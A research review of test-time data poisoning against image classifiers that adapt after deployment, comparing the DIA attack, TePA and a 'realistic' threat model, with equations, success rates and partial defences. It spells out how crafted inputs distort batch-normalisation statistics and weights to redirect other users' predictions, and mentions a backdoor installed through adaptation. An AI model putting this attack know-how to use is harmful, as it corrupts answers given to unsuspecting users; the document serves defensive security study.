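# Realistic threat models for poisoning models that adapt at test time

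## How a model adapts to its inputs, and how one user can affect another

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods update a machine-learning model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs that people send it to classify. Most of the research concerns image recognition, where a classifier that does well on clean photographs can do badly on ones taken in fog, in poor light or through a dirty lens. Because an adapting model learns from the inputs it receives, someone who sends it crafted inputs can change the answers that other people get. Researchers call this test-time data poisoning. How dangerous it is depends on what the attacker can see, how much they can send and how long the damage lasts, all of which depend on how the model adapts.

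### Why a good classifier fails on new data

A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, called the source data, and its later accuracy depends on new inputs resembling those examples. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a driving system trained on images of clear weather that then encounters fog and snow. Snow changes the pixels in an image of a car, but the correct label is still "car". This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same.

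Researchers measure the problem with three public test sets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital damage. For example, Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in low light, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Each corruption has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5, so each image has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to two collections of much smaller images, with 10 and 100 classes.

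These corruptions are not attacks, because nobody tailors them to a particular model. The benchmarks also measure average performance, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Poisoning experiments use the corruptions to simulate natural changes in the inputs, such as bad weather. In these experiments, a benign input is typically an ordinary user's image, corrupted at severity 5 but not altered by the attacker.

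In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran a standard CIFAR-10 network on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 86.90% at severity 1 and 56.49% at severity 5. TENT, a widely used adaptation method, raised these to 90.87% and 81.42%, so it helped much more where the source model was weak than where it was already good. Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or slightly more of the 75 conditions, mainly mild changes of brightness, fog and contrast. An operator who expects only mild shifts therefore has little to gain from adaptation.

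The usual alternative to test-time adaptation (TTA) is to retrain the model on the new kind of input, such as foggy images, which takes labels, source data and time. TTA needs only a source model, often a public checkpoint, and a stream of unlabeled inputs. The model answers each batch of inputs as it arrives and typically makes one small update per batch. After the first update, the current model differs from the source model, so an attacker who downloaded the public checkpoint no longer has an exact copy of the target.

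### Taking the statistics from the batch

The simplest form of TTA changes none of the weights that the network learned by training. It changes a step called batch normalisation.

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into activations, numbers that record how strongly some feature shows up, and groups them into channels, one per feature. A batch normalisation layer puts every channel on a common scale. It takes an activation $x$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learned in training:

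$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. In ordinary deployment they are fixed values from the whole training set, so an image gets the same answer regardless of who else is using the system. These fixed values no longer match the data when it shifts. Fog, for example, can change the mean and spread of many activations. Subtracting the clear-weather mean then fails to centre them, and every later layer receives values outside the range seen in training.

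Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, repaired this by computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ afresh from the test images. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, went from 39.2% to 50.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C with no further training. Batches of only eight images gave 48.6%, because the method blended the test statistics with the stored ones:

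$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

The variance follows the same rule. Here $n$ is the number of test images, and the stored statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. Adapting in this way did not improve networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the largest of them slightly worse, so the argument for using it on very large pretrained models is weaker.

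Recomputing the statistics on each batch also makes predictions depend on one another, because every image in the batch contributes to $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which affect the predictions for all the other images.

### Learning from the model's own confidence

TENT adds a learning step. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, started from the observation that confident predictions are more often correct, and used confidence as a substitute for labels. The measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 prediction has 0.06. For a batch of $B$ inputs and $C$ classes the loss is the average entropy:

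$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

where $p(c\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for input $x_i$.

TENT first computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the incoming batch and makes its predictions. It then moves each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model's weights, and the rest stay frozen. TENT doesn't use the new values until the next batch.

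A model can of course become confident without becoming right. Giving every image the same label with full certainty would bring $L$ to zero, and Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, watched a network do exactly that under severe noise. Much of the later work tries to prevent this collapse:

- Pseudo-label methods treat the model's most probable class as if it were the true label and train on it. Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) does so with a loss that tolerates wrong labels better.
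- EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, leaves uncertain and near-duplicate inputs out of the update and penalises changes to the weights that matter most on source-like data.
- SAR, the method of the 2023 paper on unstable adaptation, also drops uncertain inputs. It steers the weights towards a region where a bad update does little harm, and resets them when the loss signals collapse.
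- CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow running average of the adapting one. The averaged copy supplies the pseudo-labels and the answers, and at each step a random 1% or so of the adapting weights go back to their source values.
- ROID, from Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, averages the current weights with the source weights after every step, which limits how far they can drift.

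Normalisation is still at the centre of the field: *AcTTA* (2026) notes that most approaches concentrate their adaptation on normalisation layers or feature statistics.

In the CoTTA experiments, Wang and colleagues let models adapt through all 15 corruptions in turn at severity 5, with no reset between them and no attacker. The average error rates, in per cent, were:

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
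|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 |

Readers need these baselines to interpret attack results. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT without an attacker does worse than no adaptation at all. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, found the same before adding any poison, with 60.25% error for TENT against 46.23% for the source model. A 70% error rate under attack would be modestly above TENT's error without an attacker on that benchmark, but far above CoTTA's.

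### Harm through shared statistics

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the first attacks. It identified two ways one user's input can affect another user's answer, through the shared mean and variance of the batch and through the weight update.

The effect on statistics is simple enough to work by hand. Take one channel in one layer and a batch of 200 inputs. Suppose that benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, that $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. With no attacker, a benign activation of 1 comes out of the layer as 1. Now let 10 of the 200 inputs be poisoned, each with an activation of 10. The batch mean becomes

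$$\mu = \frac{190\times 0+10\times 10}{200}=0.5$$

and the variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, becomes

$$\sigma^2=\frac{190\times 1+10\times 100}{200}-0.5^2=5.70$$

The benign activation of 1 now comes out as $(1-0.5)/\sqrt{5.70}\approx 0.21$, about a fifth of its proper strength, even though nobody altered that user's image. With 40 poisoned inputs, the mean is 2 and the variance 16.8, and the same activation comes out as about −0.24. Many networks follow normalisation with a step that sets negative values to zero, which would remove the feature altogether.

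For a poison share $p$ and a poisoned activation $a$, the mean is $pa$ and the variance is $(1-p)(1+pa^2)$. A benign activation of 1 changes sign once $pa$ exceeds 1, so an attacker can use fewer inputs if they are more extreme. Out of 200 inputs, the flip takes more than 20 poisoned ones at $a=10$ but only seven at $a=30$. Blending in the stored statistics weakens the effect. In the 10-input case, if the operator weighted a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1 equally with the batch statistics, the activation would be about 0.41 instead of 0.21.

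The example overstates the attacker's power in one way, because real attackers choose pixels and cannot set an activation directly. Whether an image can push a channel ten standard deviations from the benign mean depends on the network and on how much the attacker may alter the image. The example also understates the attacker's power, because a deep network has many normalisation layers and a distortion in one changes the inputs to the next. An attacker can therefore search for images whose small effects add up across layers.

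TENT recomputes the statistics for each batch, so this damage ends with the batch, and the attacker's inputs have to be in the same batch as the victim's. Group and layer normalisation, two alternatives to batch normalisation, compute their statistics within a single input, so one user's input cannot affect another's at this step. Niu and colleagues recommended networks that use them for their stability under mixed data and small batches, not as a defence against attackers.

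### Harm through lasting changes to the weights

The weight update affects people who never share a batch with the attacker, because the next batch passes through the altered weights. In TENT, the gradient that updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is an average over the batch, so inputs with larger gradients can have more influence. Suppose 10 of 200 inputs are poisoned and each produces a gradient 19 times as large as a benign one. If all the gradients point the same way, the poisoned inputs supply half of the total, though they make up only 5% of the batch. Niu and colleagues found that certain noisy inputs with large gradients can disrupt adaptation in this way even without an attacker.

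Lasting changes to a model can do great damage even when all the data is benign. When Wang and colleagues ran TENT through the CIFAR-100-C sequence, its error was 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the fifteenth, JPEG compression. On that last corruption, the source model and the method that refreshes only the batch statistics both had an error of 41.2%. TENT's error rose because its weights had drifted, not because the images were harder. Without labels to correct its early mistakes, the model trained on them and made more.

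This drift does not always happen. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when they ran TENT for 256 batches on CIFAR-10-C, whereas Marsden and colleagues found that few methods kept working well on ImageNet-C when each corruption lasted for 50,000 images. Slow averaging helps but may not be enough. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, and CoTTA, even with a very slow average, eventually fell behind the alternative technique it tested. An attacker might only have to push a model in a direction it already tends to drift. However, later benign inputs also update the weights and may undo some of the harm.

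Defences against lasting changes to the model can miss harm within a single batch, and vice versa. Resetting the model to its source weights after every batch stops any lasting change, but a poisoned input still distorts the statistics of its own batch. EATA's filters keep a suspicious input out of the weight update, but only after it has passed through the network and contributed to the batch's mean and variance. Test-time training (TTT) updates the network on one image at a time by having it guess the angle of a rotated copy. It has no shared batch to distort, but it remains open to lasting changes.

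The two effects are not fully separate. DUA, one of the methods attacked in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023), uses no gradients but keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. A distorted mean therefore carries over to later inputs, as a distorted weight would. In TENT the two effects also compound, because the gradients come from activations that the poisoned statistics have already distorted.

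### Neither evasion nor training-data poisoning

In evasion, the best-known attack on classifiers, someone alters their own input so that a fixed model misclassifies it. Test-time poisoning instead alters someone else's input and leaves the victim's unchanged. Many evasion attacks without access to the weights work by trial and error, sending slight variations of an image and observing the model's answers. This is harder against an adapting model because, as Su and colleagues point out, the model changes with each query.

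Test-time poisoning is more closely related to training-data poisoning, in which the attacker plants bad examples in the data before the model is trained. Cong and colleagues argue that poisoning at test time is harder. A model in training processes a planted example many times and adjusts all of its weights, whereas an adapting model usually processes an input once and adjusts a small part of itself. Benign inputs also keep arriving in the same stream, and the attacker has to limit queries to avoid detection. These difficulties are real, but the attacker gets access much more easily. Any user of the service can submit inputs, whereas training-data poisoning requires a way to get examples into somebody's dataset. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) makes the two kinds of poisoning more alike. It uses adaptation to install a backdoor, a hidden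 trigger that makes the model misclassify any input carrying it, in a model trained on clean data.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two studies can test attacks on the same method with the same benchmark and reach different conclusions about the danger because their threat models differ.

An attacker may want to raise the error rate on all benign inputs (an indiscriminate attack) or to force a chosen wrong label onto a chosen victim input (a targeted attack). Studies of targeted attacks report an attack success rate, which is the share of victim inputs that receive the attacker's label. Su and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the error rate on benign inputs, so their figures are not comparable with those from targeted studies.

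Attackers fall into three classes according to what they know about the model. A white-box attacker sees the current weights, including every update so far. A grey-box attacker knows the source model but not its weights after adaptation. A black-box attacker knows no weights and can only submit inputs, with or without seeing the outputs. Attackers who lack the current weights usually craft their inputs on a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the target. In practice, these labels are used loosely. Su and colleagues classify the attack of Cong and colleagues as grey-box, although that attacker sees neither weights nor outputs but knows roughly what data the target was trained on.

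An attacker who can read other users' benign images in a batch can tailor the poison to them. Wu and colleagues allow for this access and suggest that a malicious insider might have it. Su and colleagues rule it out, arguing that cloud services do not show customers each other's queries.

The attack budget includes the number of poisoned inputs and their share of the batch or stream. For example, 10 poisoned inputs in a batch of 200 is a share of 5%. The budget also includes the perturbation bound, the most that any pixel may change. A bound of 8/255 allows a shift of about 3% of the brightness range, which is hard to see. Some experiments set no bound and accept any valid image. The budget also counts the attacker's queries, including harmless ones sent only to learn about the model. Finally, the budget covers timing, since an attacker may get to poison the model before any other user arrives,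 or may have to do so while benign users are sending inputs to the same stream, either steadily or in bursts.

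## The case that adapting models are severely exposed

The most alarming results on test-time poisoning come from experiments with a very well-informed attacker. In 2023 Wu and colleagues introduced the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). With ten crafted images in a batch of 200, the attacker could almost always make the model give someone else's unaltered photograph a chosen label. People who think adapting models are severely exposed cite results like this one and argue that operators should judge a system by the most capable attacker it could face.

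### What the attacker knows and may do

In this scenario, an operator trains or downloads a source model and adapts it to each batch of inputs. The attacker knows the model's weights just before the batch arrives, and can read every benign input in the batch but not change any. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access. The attacker cannot access the training data or training process, and in most of the experiments does not need to know which adaptation method the operator uses.

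In the main tests, the attacker adds a fixed number of images to the batch and can use any images with valid pixel values. The tests set no further limit because the attack leaves the victim's image unchanged, and nobody depends on the labels of the poisoned images. An evasion attack, by contrast, has to keep the altered image recognisable because its label is the one that matters. An operator might still notice strange inputs, so the researchers also tested disguised images, which worked, but the attacker needed more of them.

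Some versions of the attack assume more than read access. The version that aims to raise the error rate for everyone also uses the correct labels of the benign inputs. An insider could label 200 photographs by eye or use the model's own predictions as a rough substitute.

### How the attack finds its images

The attacker has to choose images for a model that does not exist yet, because the batch itself will determine the statistics and weights that produce the answers. In this set-up the model updates on a batch first and then answers with the updated weights, so poison can do harm through the statistics and the weights at once. Wu and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

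$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(X)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_A^*=\arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{\text{TTA}}\big(X;\,\theta_A,\,\mu(X),\,\sigma^2(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the whole batch, made up of the poisoned inputs $X_{\text{mal}}$ and the benign ones. In the inner problem, on the right, the operator takes the batch as given and adjusts the trainable weights $\theta_A$ to lower the adaptation loss, such as TENT's entropy. The full adapted model $\theta^*(X)$ consists of the adjusted weights, the new batch statistics and the frozen weights. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned inputs so that the adapted model does what the attacker wants.

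What the attacker wants goes into $L_{\text{attack}}$. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives label $y$ a high probability. The three goals are then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one victim:}&\quad \ell(f(x_v),t)\\
\text{everyone:}&\quad -\ell(f(X_b),y_b)\\
\text{one victim, quietly:}&\quad \ell(f(x_v),t)+\omega\,\ell(f(X_o),y_o)
\end{aligned}$$

Minimising the first expression pushes the victim $x_v$ towards the wrong label $t$. Minimising the second pushes all the benign inputs $X_b$ away from their correct labels $y_b$. The third adds a penalty for disturbing the other benign inputs $X_o$, and the weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about going unnoticed.

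The attacker searches for the poisoned images with projected gradient descent, a standard method. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would change $L_{\text{attack}}$, moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that helps the attack, clips any value outside the valid range, and repeats this 500 times.

A full version of the attack would include the operator's weight update in each of those 500 rounds and calculate how the pixels affect it. Wu and colleagues found that they could leave this out. The methods they attacked take only one small step per batch, which barely changes the weights, so the attacker can treat the weights as fixed and recompute only the batch statistics. Success rates for the two versions mostly differed by less than one percentage point, and the full version took about ten times as long. Because the shorter version ignores the weight update, the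 attacker doesn't need to know the adaptation method. For the same reason, the main results mostly measure harm through shared statistics, not lasting changes to the weights.

The shortcut works less well when the operator adapts more aggressively. With ten poisoned inputs on ImageNet-C, raising the learning rate to five times the default reduced the attack's success rate against TENT from 98.67% to 87.73%, and also lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. An attacker could try putting the weight update back into the calculation, but would then have to know the adaptation method.

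A single normalised channel shows what the search exploits. Suppose that the channel contributes to the victim's output with weight $w$, that the batch has $n$ inputs and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the victim's activation and one poisoned activation lie $z_v$ and $z_i$ standard deviations from the batch mean. Raising the poisoned activation $x_i$ slightly changes the victim's output $f$ at the rate

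$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{w}{n\sigma}\,\big(1+z_v z_i\big)$$

The derivation in the paper's appendix has a minus sign in place of the plus, which appears to be a mistake. One input among 200 has little influence by default because of the $n$ in the denominator, but the product $z_v z_i$ can increase it. If the victim's activation is one standard deviation above the mean, a poisoned activation ten standard deviations above the mean has eleven times the influence of one at the mean, for the same $\sigma$. The attacker can use this in every channel of every normalisation layer, and the ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-C tests has 53 such layers.

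### Redirecting one victim

For each targeted trial, Wu and colleagues took a batch of 200 inputs, chose one benign input as the victim and picked a wrong label at random. The benign images covered all 15 corruptions at severity 3, which is milder than the severity 5 used in many later poisoning experiments. They ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C.

They attacked six adaptation methods. One only refreshes the batch statistics, and another is TENT. The other four use pseudo-labels (PL). Hard PL is the basic version and robust PL is RPL, while soft PL trains on the full set of probabilities and conjugate PL on labels derived from the loss that trained the source model. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

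| | Batch statistics only | TENT | Hard PL | Soft PL | Robust PL | Conjugate PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 10 poisoned inputs | 99.47 | 98.67 | 96.53 | 94.13 | 96.00 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 40 poisoned inputs | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 40 poisoned inputs | 92.80 | 83.87 | 84.27 | 82.93 | 86.93 | 85.47 |

The lowest success rate on ImageNet-C, 92.80%, is 348 successes in 375 trials, with the attacker controlling 5% of the batch. Without an attack, a victim would receive a given wrong label about once in 2,000 trials if the model's mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

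CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack. The attacker needed 40 poisoned inputs, a fifth of the batch, to reach a success rate of at least 82.93% against every method. Network type and image size can't fully explain the difference, because CIFAR-100-C shares both and was much easier to attack. The model's confidence probably matters. Attacks succeeded more often on severely corrupted images, which Wu and colleagues attribute to less confident predictions. With only five poisoned inputs against batch statistics on ImageNet-C, the attacker redirected all 25 victims under defocus blur but only 12 of 25 under brightness, the corruption the model handles best. Samples of 25 are small, but the pattern is a problem for operators because a model is most exposed in the conditions where adaptation is most useful.

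The result holds across different networks and search procedures. With 40 poisoned inputs on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded at least 64% of the time against VGG-19, an older design with fewer normalisation layers, and at least 89% of the time against a wide residual network. With ten poisoned inputs, it succeeded in at least 86% of trials against two ResNet-50 models whose training included heavy image distortion, a common way to improve robustness to corruption. Searching with a different optimisation method gave almost the same figures on the CIFAR benchmarks.

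Filtering out uncertain inputs before the weight update had mixed effects. Wu and colleagues tested ETA, a version of EATA that keeps its filter but not its penalty on changing important weights. On ImageNet-C with ten poisoned inputs, the attack succeeded in 81.60% of trials against ETA and 98.67% against TENT. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned inputs, it succeeded more often against ETA (89.87%) than against TENT (83.87%). The filter leaves the distorted batch statistics in place.

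### Harming everyone, or one person quietly

In the indiscriminate version of the attack, which aims for general disruption, 20 poisoned inputs in a batch of 200 raised TENT's error rate on benign ImageNet-C inputs from 45.45% to 75.01%. Without an attack, all six methods had improved accuracy on this benchmark by more than 12 points, whereas the poison lowered TENT's accuracy by almost 30. That is about 53 extra mistakes among the 180 benign inputs, or between two and three per poisoned input. The attack did much less damage per poisoned input on CIFAR-10-C, an easier benchmark. There, 40 poisoned inputs raised TENT's error rate from 10.47% to 27.01%, which is fewer than one extra mistake per poisoned input.

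A targeted attack with 40 poisoned inputs can also damage other predictions and so attract attention. The quiet version reduces this damage. On CIFAR-10-C, with batch statistics only and $\omega=0.1$, other users lost about two points of accuracy while the attacker still succeeded in more than 75% of trials. An operator would have trouble spotting a two-point drop in a service that receives no labels and whose accuracy already varies with weather conditions.

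Wu and colleagues also tried a cruder attack on test-time training (TTT), which has no shared batch statistics to distort. They mixed upside-down images into the stream to disrupt TTT's rotation-guessing task. With 40 of them among 200 CIFAR-10-C inputs, the error rate on benign inputs rose from 14.50% to 25.39%. The attacker needed only a general idea of how the method works, without access to the weights or anyone else's images. The damage is smaller than in the ImageNet-C attacks, but it suggests that replacing batch normalisation would not remove the problem.

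### Partial defences

Since the damage comes mainly from the batch statistics, the obvious remedy is to go back to the stored ones from training, which the attacker cannot touch. Unfortunately, this also loses what adaptation gained: when Wu and colleagues did this while leaving the weight updates on, accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 50 points, depending on the benchmark and method. They looked for compromises instead:

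- **Blending.** They weighted the stored statistics at 0.6 and the batch statistics at 0.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-C held up at this weighting and declined when the stored statistics counted for more.
- **Protecting the last layers.** Comparing statistics with and without poison, they found little difference in most layers and a jump in the last few. Using only stored statistics in the last 8 layers, on top of blending, lowered the success rate against a standard ResNet-50 by about 40 points with 20 poisoned inputs. Extending this to 16 layers cost about two points of accuracy.
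- **A sturdier source model.** Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked images while it learns. With eight poisoned inputs, it lowered the success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 points, but with 32 the attacker still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Blending and layer protection together lowered the attack's success rate by about 50 points for the standard model and 40 for the adversarially trained ones. An attacker with 20 inputs would still redirect about half of all victims in the standard model. Wu and colleagues reported in the preprint that with 40 inputs, the two measures lowered the success rate by only about 20 points. They also pointed out that an operator has to choose the blending weight without data from the shifted conditions, which is needed to tell which weight is best.

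A later defence, *MedBN* (2024), addresses the same weakness by computing the statistics from the median, which a few extreme values barely move. In the earlier example, ten poisoned activations of 10 moved the mean of a batch of 200 to 0.5. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, the median moves only to about 0.07, and it would stay there even if the poisoned activations were 1,000. The attacker can still shift the median by sending more inputs. *MedBN* works with most existing methods that adapt batch normalisation layers, so the 2023 success rates describe the methods as they stood then, not the best protection now available.

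### Why judge a system by its strongest attacker

A well-informed attacker can achieve anything a less-informed one can with the same number of inputs, because they can ignore what they don't need. A defence that holds against the best possible attack by someone who sees everything therefore also holds against everyone who sees less. If a defence has only stopped a poorly informed attacker, it may still fail against a better-informed one. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies poisoning where separate users adapt a model and a central process combines their updates, makes this case for white-box tests, in which the attacker has full access to the model. It calls such access unrealistic but keeps it as an upper bound for evaluation.

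Easy tests have also misled researchers before. Some had proposed adapting at test time as a defence against evasion attacks, but later evaluations found that it added little robustness. Wu and colleagues tried one of these methods, Dent, against their own attack. It helped somewhat with 20 poisoned inputs, but with 40 the attacker still redirected the victim in 98.40% of trials on a standard ImageNet model.

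Su and colleagues found that a surrogate model can stand in for the current weights quite well, although they doubt that the overall danger is so great. Their finding weakens the reasonable objection that real attackers don't have those weights. Relying on the weights staying secret also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The current weights make a poor key even though they change with every batch, because a good key is random and these weights follow from a starting point that is often public and from inputs that the attacker partly supplies.

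A method that only refreshes batch statistics never changes its learned weights, so anyone who has the source checkpoint also has the current weights. The same is true of a system that resets to its source weights after every batch. Wu and colleagues took their ImageNet models from a public library, and of the six methods they tested on ImageNet-C, their attack succeeded most often against the one that only refreshes statistics. The white-box assumption that an attacker knows the weights is therefore much more plausible for this simplest kind of adaptation than for TENT or CoTTA.

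Reading other people's inputs is harder for outsiders than for insiders. Employees, contractors and anyone with stolen credentials might be able to read a queue of images without permission to alter the images or the model. Poisoning would let them influence answers that their permissions were meant to protect. The victim's image and the stored source model would both remain unchanged, so checking either for tampering would find nothing.

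### What the upper bound leaves open

The DIA results show that a few well-chosen inputs can do great damage to a batch, but not how likely an attacker is to be able to choose them that well. A 98% success rate for an attacker with full knowledge is compatible with 90% or 5% for an outsider, and the methods' ranking by exposure might also be different.

The measured figures may also understate the worst case, because an experiment measures only the best attack found so far, not the best one possible. The simplified version of DIA sometimes beat the full version, even though the full version used more information. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned inputs, for example, the simplified version reached 83.87% and the full version 82.80%. Wu and colleagues expected more rounds of search or several starting points to raise their success rates.

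The experiments also favor the attacker by letting them see the finished batch, run 500 rounds of calculation on it and insert the poison before the model processes it. A batch job that waits overnight might leave time for this, but a service that answers in a fraction of a second would not, unless the attacker could predict the batch's contents. The researchers also fit the poison to the same benign inputs on which they measure the damage, so the results provide little evidence about the effect on users in later batches.

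Wu and colleagues acknowledged the main limits of their attack. In the preprint, they wrote that full knowledge of the batch might be hard to obtain in practice, since some users keep their images secret, and suggested that an attacker could use similar images from the internet instead. In the final version, they replaced that passage with a small test of an attacker who cannot see the benign inputs. The attack remained largely effective, though less so with very few poisoned inputs. They still say that hiding the network's design and weights could make the attack harder, and leave that problem to future work.

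Later researchers examined both limits under different assumptions. Su and colleagues denied the attacker access to the current weights and to other users' inputs, and a version of DIA modified for those restrictions did little damage to most methods. The 2026 attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* uses a trigger meant to make the model misclassify only the intended victim, so that the overall pattern of predictions still looks natural.

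## The case that strong assumptions overstate the risk

Su and colleagues agree that poisoned inputs can harm an adapting model, and they designed two attacks that do. But they argue that earlier experiments gave attackers knowledge and opportunities that an ordinary customer of a cloud service would lack. Without those advantages, the earlier attacks did little damage to most adaptation methods. They concluded that test-time adaptation is "more robust than previously believed".

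### Four rules for a realistic attacker

The current weights sit on the operator's server and change with every batch, so a customer does not normally see them. Su and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who lacks the current weights but knows the network's architecture and source weights, because many operators start from a well-known public checkpoint.

Customers also cannot normally read each other's inputs. In DIA, however, Wu and colleagues fitted the poison to the same benign images on which they then counted the errors. Su and colleagues argue that such poison may only distort the statistics of that batch, without corrupting the adaptation process, and that the results therefore exaggerate the risk.

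The third rule is that every input the attacker sends should count toward the budget, including harmless ones sent to gather information, because a single account that queries a service repeatedly may trigger an alarm. Su and colleagues follow this rule by doing the trial and error on a surrogate model on the attacker's own machine. Crafting an image takes 40 rounds of calculation there, and the service receives only the finished image.

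In a realistic attack, the poison also has to arrive while the model is adapting and other people are using it. TePA, an attack by Cong and colleagues, instead sends all the poison before any benign user arrives. They found that the model inevitably recovers afterwards, although they consider the temporary damage enough to cause a safety incident.

Su and colleagues call their setting realistic test-time data poisoning (RTTDP), and compare it with the two earlier attacks on every rule except the budget:

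| | Sees the current weights | Reads other users' inputs | When the poison arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | Yes | Yes | During adaptation |
| TePA | No | No | Before adaptation |
| RTTDP | No | No | During adaptation |

These rules are based on how cloud services usually work, not on a survey of deployed systems. They describe an outside customer fairly well but an insider badly.

### The test

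Su and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the model adapting to each corruption in turn. On the CIFAR benchmarks, they attacked seven adaptation methods: TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR, CoTTA, ROID and TTAC. TTAC adjusts the whole network so that the features of test images match those of the source data. On ImageNet-C, they attacked only TENT, SAR, CoTTA and ROID.

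The attacker either spreads the poison evenly through the stream or concentrates it in a short period. The score is the error rate on benign inputs. The rules tightly limit what the attacker knows but allow heavy poisoning, since the attacker supplies half of all inputs and may change any pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

Su and colleagues rebuilt DIA and TePA to fit the rules and borrowed three more attacks from neighbouring fields. One, MaxCE, is a standard evasion attack that makes the model as wrong as possible about the attacker's own images. The other two, Unlearnable Examples and Adversarial Poisoning, come from work on poisoning training data.

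### What the earlier attacks achieved

The table below shows error rates, in per cent, on CIFAR-10-C with evenly spread poison. Su and colleagues designed the attacks in the last two columns.

| | No attack | DIA, rebuilt | TePA, rebuilt | High-entropy | Balanced low-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 26.04 | 33.78 | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 21.87 | 22.36 | 72.40 | 51.99 |
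| EATA | 18.03 | 18.94 | 23.37 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 18.56 | 17.75 | 18.67 | 34.00 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 19.46 | 19.53 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.72 | 16.57 | 17.54 | 18.12 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.77 | 18.76 | 17.00 | 19.06 |
| Average | 18.28 | 20.05 | 21.73 | 36.25 | 35.61 |

When the attacker controlled half the stream, the rebuilt DIA raised the average error by less than two points and the rebuilt TePA raised it by about three and a half. Most of the increase came from TENT. On ImageNet-C, the average error rose from 60.30% to 62.79% under DIA and to 65.72% under TePA.

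The CIFAR-100-C results support this case less well. The rebuilt TePA raised RPL's error from 47.12% to 81.98%, and DIA raised it to 68.42%. The damage was again uneven, with DIA raising the average error across the five methods other than TENT and RPL by only 1.1 points and TePA by 2.7. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to TENT and RPL learning from every input without filtering. The earlier attacks thus remain dangerous to the simplest methods on some data, even under the new rules.

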